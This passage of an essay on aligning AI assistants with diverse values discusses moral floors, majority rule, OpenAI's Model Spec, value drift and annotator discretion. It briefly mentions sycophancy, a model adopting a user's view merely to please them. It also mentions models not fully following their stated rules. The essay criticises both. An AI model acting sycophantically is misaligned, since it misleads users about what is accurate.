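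On this account, how an assistant should treat a view depends on the setting. A debate coach should help the doctor make her best case against assisted dying, while an assistant that informs patients about the law should not try to persuade them. A medical assistant should correct the father's belief about vaccines, but one that helps a novelist write a character like him has no reason to interrupt with corrections. A general-purpose assistant's role is less clear because it may act as a coach, a nurse and a novelist's helper within an hour.

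Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that matching preferences is the wrong goal, but object that the negotiation could approve bad standards. If most parties tolerate bribery, they may agree on an assistant that helps people pay bribes. Excluding those parties, or ruling out such an agreement, would require a standard that did not come from the negotiation. A small group may also have to accept poor terms because it needs an agreement more than the others do.

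To handle the false belief, an assistant could ask people what they would prefer if a belief of theirs turned out to be wrong, an idea Kazeev and Phan credit to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The father might answer that he would then want his child vaccinated, which separates his values from his mistake. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions a real improvement on ordinary feedback but incomplete, because people's existing beliefs can bias their answers and accuracy would still depend on what people prefer.

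### A moral floor

Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to meet certain fixed standards before adapting to anyone's values. Their argument has five main steps:

1. People often reward answers that they would not want on reflection. They say they want the truth, for example, but give better ratings to answers that agree with them.
2. Some common preferences keep harmful practices going, including practices that people say they want to escape.
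3. An AI system that reproduces those preferences will strengthen the practices.
4. Competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness can be judged by something other than popular opinion.
5. Developers should therefore secure these four first and adapt to different values only within the limits they set.

Of the four standards, competence is the goal, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints that the assistant may not violate to get a better result. If it cannot meet all three, it refuses.

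Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan allow two kinds of adaptation. The first is surface adaptation, which covers language, formality and dietary defaults, including the Jain user's meals. The second covers value tradeoffs, such as economic growth against conservation, where no outside standard makes one side clearly correct. An assistant should present the range of reasonable views on these tradeoffs, which would presumably include assisted dying. The father's belief violates the accuracy constraint. The lawfulness constraint rules out helping the man wherever stalking is a crime, and Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits for requests that are lawful but harmful.

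The honesty constraint also limits how an assistant should serve Clara, who prefers gentle answers. The assistant may choose its words carefully and decide which problem to raise first, but it may not describe a hopeless business plan as promising. It also may not exaggerate the plan's faults to make her abandon it, because Kazeev and Phan rule out lies told for a person's own good as well as lies told to please.

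#### Does the floor exclude too much or too little?

The floor excludes views held by majorities as well as minorities. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which 54 percent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services, and 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain services. These figures are weak evidence about values, because people can believe that connections work, or rely on them when nothing else does, and still want a fairer system. Kazeev and Phan describe such behavior as a rational response to bad institutions. The estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary for raising a child is better evidence, because it measures what people approve of.

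Critics may object that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defense of it comes from some tradition, but reply that its parts can be judged by an outside standard, while the values it excludes, such as opinions about gender roles, cannot. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the speaker believes, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

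The reply is convincing for accuracy, but it exposes a gap in the protection of minorities. Suppose a country openly bans a small religion and enforces the ban on everyone alike. The ban need not be inaccurate, dishonest or unpredictable. Kazeev and Phan say that valuing the rule of law does not mean obeying every statute, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. Condemning the ban would therefore require a further principle, such as equality or religious freedom, and people dispute values of that kind.

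Physical punishment of children raises a similar difficulty. It is still legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the lawfulness constraint does not exclude it everywhere. Kazeev and Phan point to evidence that it harms children, which an accurate assistant should report. But a parent who accepts that evidence and still puts obedience first disagrees about which outcome matters most, and they treat a contested choice of goal as a legitimate value tradeoff. The floor therefore protects better against false beliefs than against some of the harmful values that motivated it.

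### Can a tally of preferences show what is right?

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to every method that derives ethics from observed preferences alone. A tally of preferences is a fact about what people want, and such facts don't imply what anyone ought to do. They give the example of inferring that dishonesty is ethical from the premise that few people are honest, which would be invalid even if the conclusion were true.

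A developer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people sometimes cheat and some societies have practiced slavery.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply the objection to the Moral Machine. Suppose that people in some culture place less value on the lives of an ethnic minority. A car that followed their average preferences would have the same bias. The site's designers avoided this by leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas, but that omission was itself an ethical choice, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out, and the designers could not have derived it from the data.

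Preferences still matter in their alternative, which starts from principles such as respect for autonomy and uses observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. Serving potatoes is normally harmless, but secretly serving them to a Jain guest violates the guest's autonomy because of the guest's beliefs. Choosing the principles is difficult because people who disagree about assisted dying often also disagree about what autonomy requires, which brings back the disagreement that Gabriel's fair principles were meant to resolve.

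The objection also applies to minorities, since being outnumbered doesn't show that they are right. But it doesn't refute one important defense of voting. Someone can accept that a vote doesn't show what is right and still think that equals who disagree but need a single rule should vote on it. This defense starts from a moral claim about fairness, so it doesn't try to derive ethics from facts alone.

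### The case for majority and average rules

Majority rule gives each person equal weight. For a choice between two options, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only non-random rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Any rule that gives a minority special protection must therefore give up one of these properties. If 21 percent of people can block what the other 79 percent want, each opponent counts as much as almost four supporters. Averaging also treats people equally, by giving everyone's value weights the same influence on the result.

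People can also predict what result a vote or an average will produce from a given set of preferences, and an outsider can check the calculation. An assistant that weighed the strength of each group's claim case by case would be harder to predict and audit.

A rule that counts everyone once also saves the developer from deciding which minorities qualify for exemptions. Once a developer exempts some groups, every other group has a reason to ask for an exemption, and the developer must judge, for example, whether a diet is a religious duty or a fashion. Groups with good lawyers or many followers may do better than those with the strongest claims.

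Majorities can be a good guide to facts. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if they share a misconception that leaves each with only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Kazeev and Phan give evidence that many misconceptions are systematic. For instance, the typical person in a high-income country underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. A vote is therefore a poor way to decide what an assistant should tell the father.

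Kazeev and Phan also doubt that aggregation in current AI systems has democratic legitimacy. They argue that a model follows the preferences of whichever people the developer happened to pay for annotations. Giving annotators equal weight doesn't give equal weight to everyone affected, and standard preference training doesn't even apply majority rule consistently. These are objections to how developers aggregate, and an openly announced vote among a representative sample would avoid most of them.

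The case for majority rule is strongest for choices like the assisted dying law, where people need a common rule and no evidence can settle the dispute. It is much weaker for the Jain user's dinner, which requires no common decision.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care.

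The model should answer questions on contested topics objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not take one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. The doctor could therefore ask for help arguing against assisted dying and get it. If she only mentioned her opinion, the model should still answer objectively rather than sycophantically.

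OpenAI's 2025 announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* separates describing a view from acting on it. OpenAI wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm. An assistant following this principle could explain to a psychologist why some men stalk former partners, but should not help a stalker.

The section on autonomy covers the difference between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning in the new text against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret sending it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. This principle applies well to the Jain user, whose assistant should not decide that a broader diet would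 make him happier. It applies less clearly to the father, because his decision also affects his child.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. One new default is to follow relevant social norms. Those norms usually come from the majority, so the default resembles assuming that a new user has the group's average preferences. Someone with unusual values can override the default, but they have to know it exists and ask for something different.

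Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. Each approach has a drawback for minorities. Users can more easily show that a model broke a rule, but the people who wrote the rule may not have thought of a small group's situation. A model with good character might handle the unforeseen case better, but its users must rely more on its judgment.

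A stated rule is also not the same as actual behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

#### When a person's values change

The new Spec also covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. This means the Jain user doesn't have to explain his diet every time, but it could also make it harder for him to give the diet up.

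Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk with a mathematical model. Each person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of the person's values and updates it at a rate λ. The assistant pulls the person toward that estimate with strength α. Meanwhile, experience pulls the person toward the values that suit their circumstances, with strength w. Suppose those circumstances shift by v at each step and nobody else influences the person. In the long run, everything moves at the same speed, so the assistant's estimate trails the person by v/λ. The person's values then trail their circumstances by

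lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the lag is five times what it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the lag falls to 1.4 times that baseline. So an assistant that serves people on their own terms needs to check often whether those terms have changed.

The equations assume that each situation has a best set of values, which is a large moral assumption. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims, and note that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. The model also pulls each person's values toward the average of their neighbors' values, and a strong enough pull can erase the differences between subcultures. An assistant that holds people to their earlier values may therefore slow a welcome change of mind in one person and help another resist pressure to conform.

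### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Developers currently make most of these decisions. OpenAI says that it writes its Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and in October it invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. Such comments may change the document, but they don't give a minority a vote or a veto.

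A company may also have interests of its own. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This goal gives a company a reason to treat a view as unreasonable just because it is unpopular, or to accept one as reasonable because its supporters are powerful.

Published principles do not settle every case, so annotators and models make many of the decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion". In its example, a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate asks for health advice. An annotator might value accuracy, referring people to experts, and reducing anxiety, but which answer the annotator chooses depends on how these principles are ranked. One ranking favors a frightening list of possible diseases, and another favors telling the user to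 relax. The recorded choice does not show which principle decided it.

In two public datasets of safety judgments, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of this discretion and often used it arbitrarily, choosing against the principles they were supposed to apply. Commercial models also differed considerably from human annotators in how they prioritized principles. Developers can reduce human discretion by having a model judge answers against a written constitution, but this moves the discretion to the model. In an early version of Anthropic's method, the model used one randomly drawn principle at a time, so which principle prevailed in a conflict depended partly on chance.

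Judges also have to weigh conflicting principles, but Buyl and colleagues note that legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, while a model can repeat the same judgment in millions of conversations. If the annotators wrongly treat a religious practice as a health risk, the people who follow it may all meet that mistake at once, with no court to appeal to.

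Kazeev and Phan recommend publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This would especially help small groups, because a challenge can succeed on its merits even when a vote would fail. A few Jain users could show that an assistant was wrong to treat their diet as an eating disorder in its meal plans, without persuading most of the public to adopt the diet. The father could use the same process to challenge what the assistant says about vaccines, but he would lose for lack of evidence. Evidence alone cannot settle disputes about assisted dying, so the reviewers would still have to decide whether an answer that offended one side was unfair or merely unwelcome.
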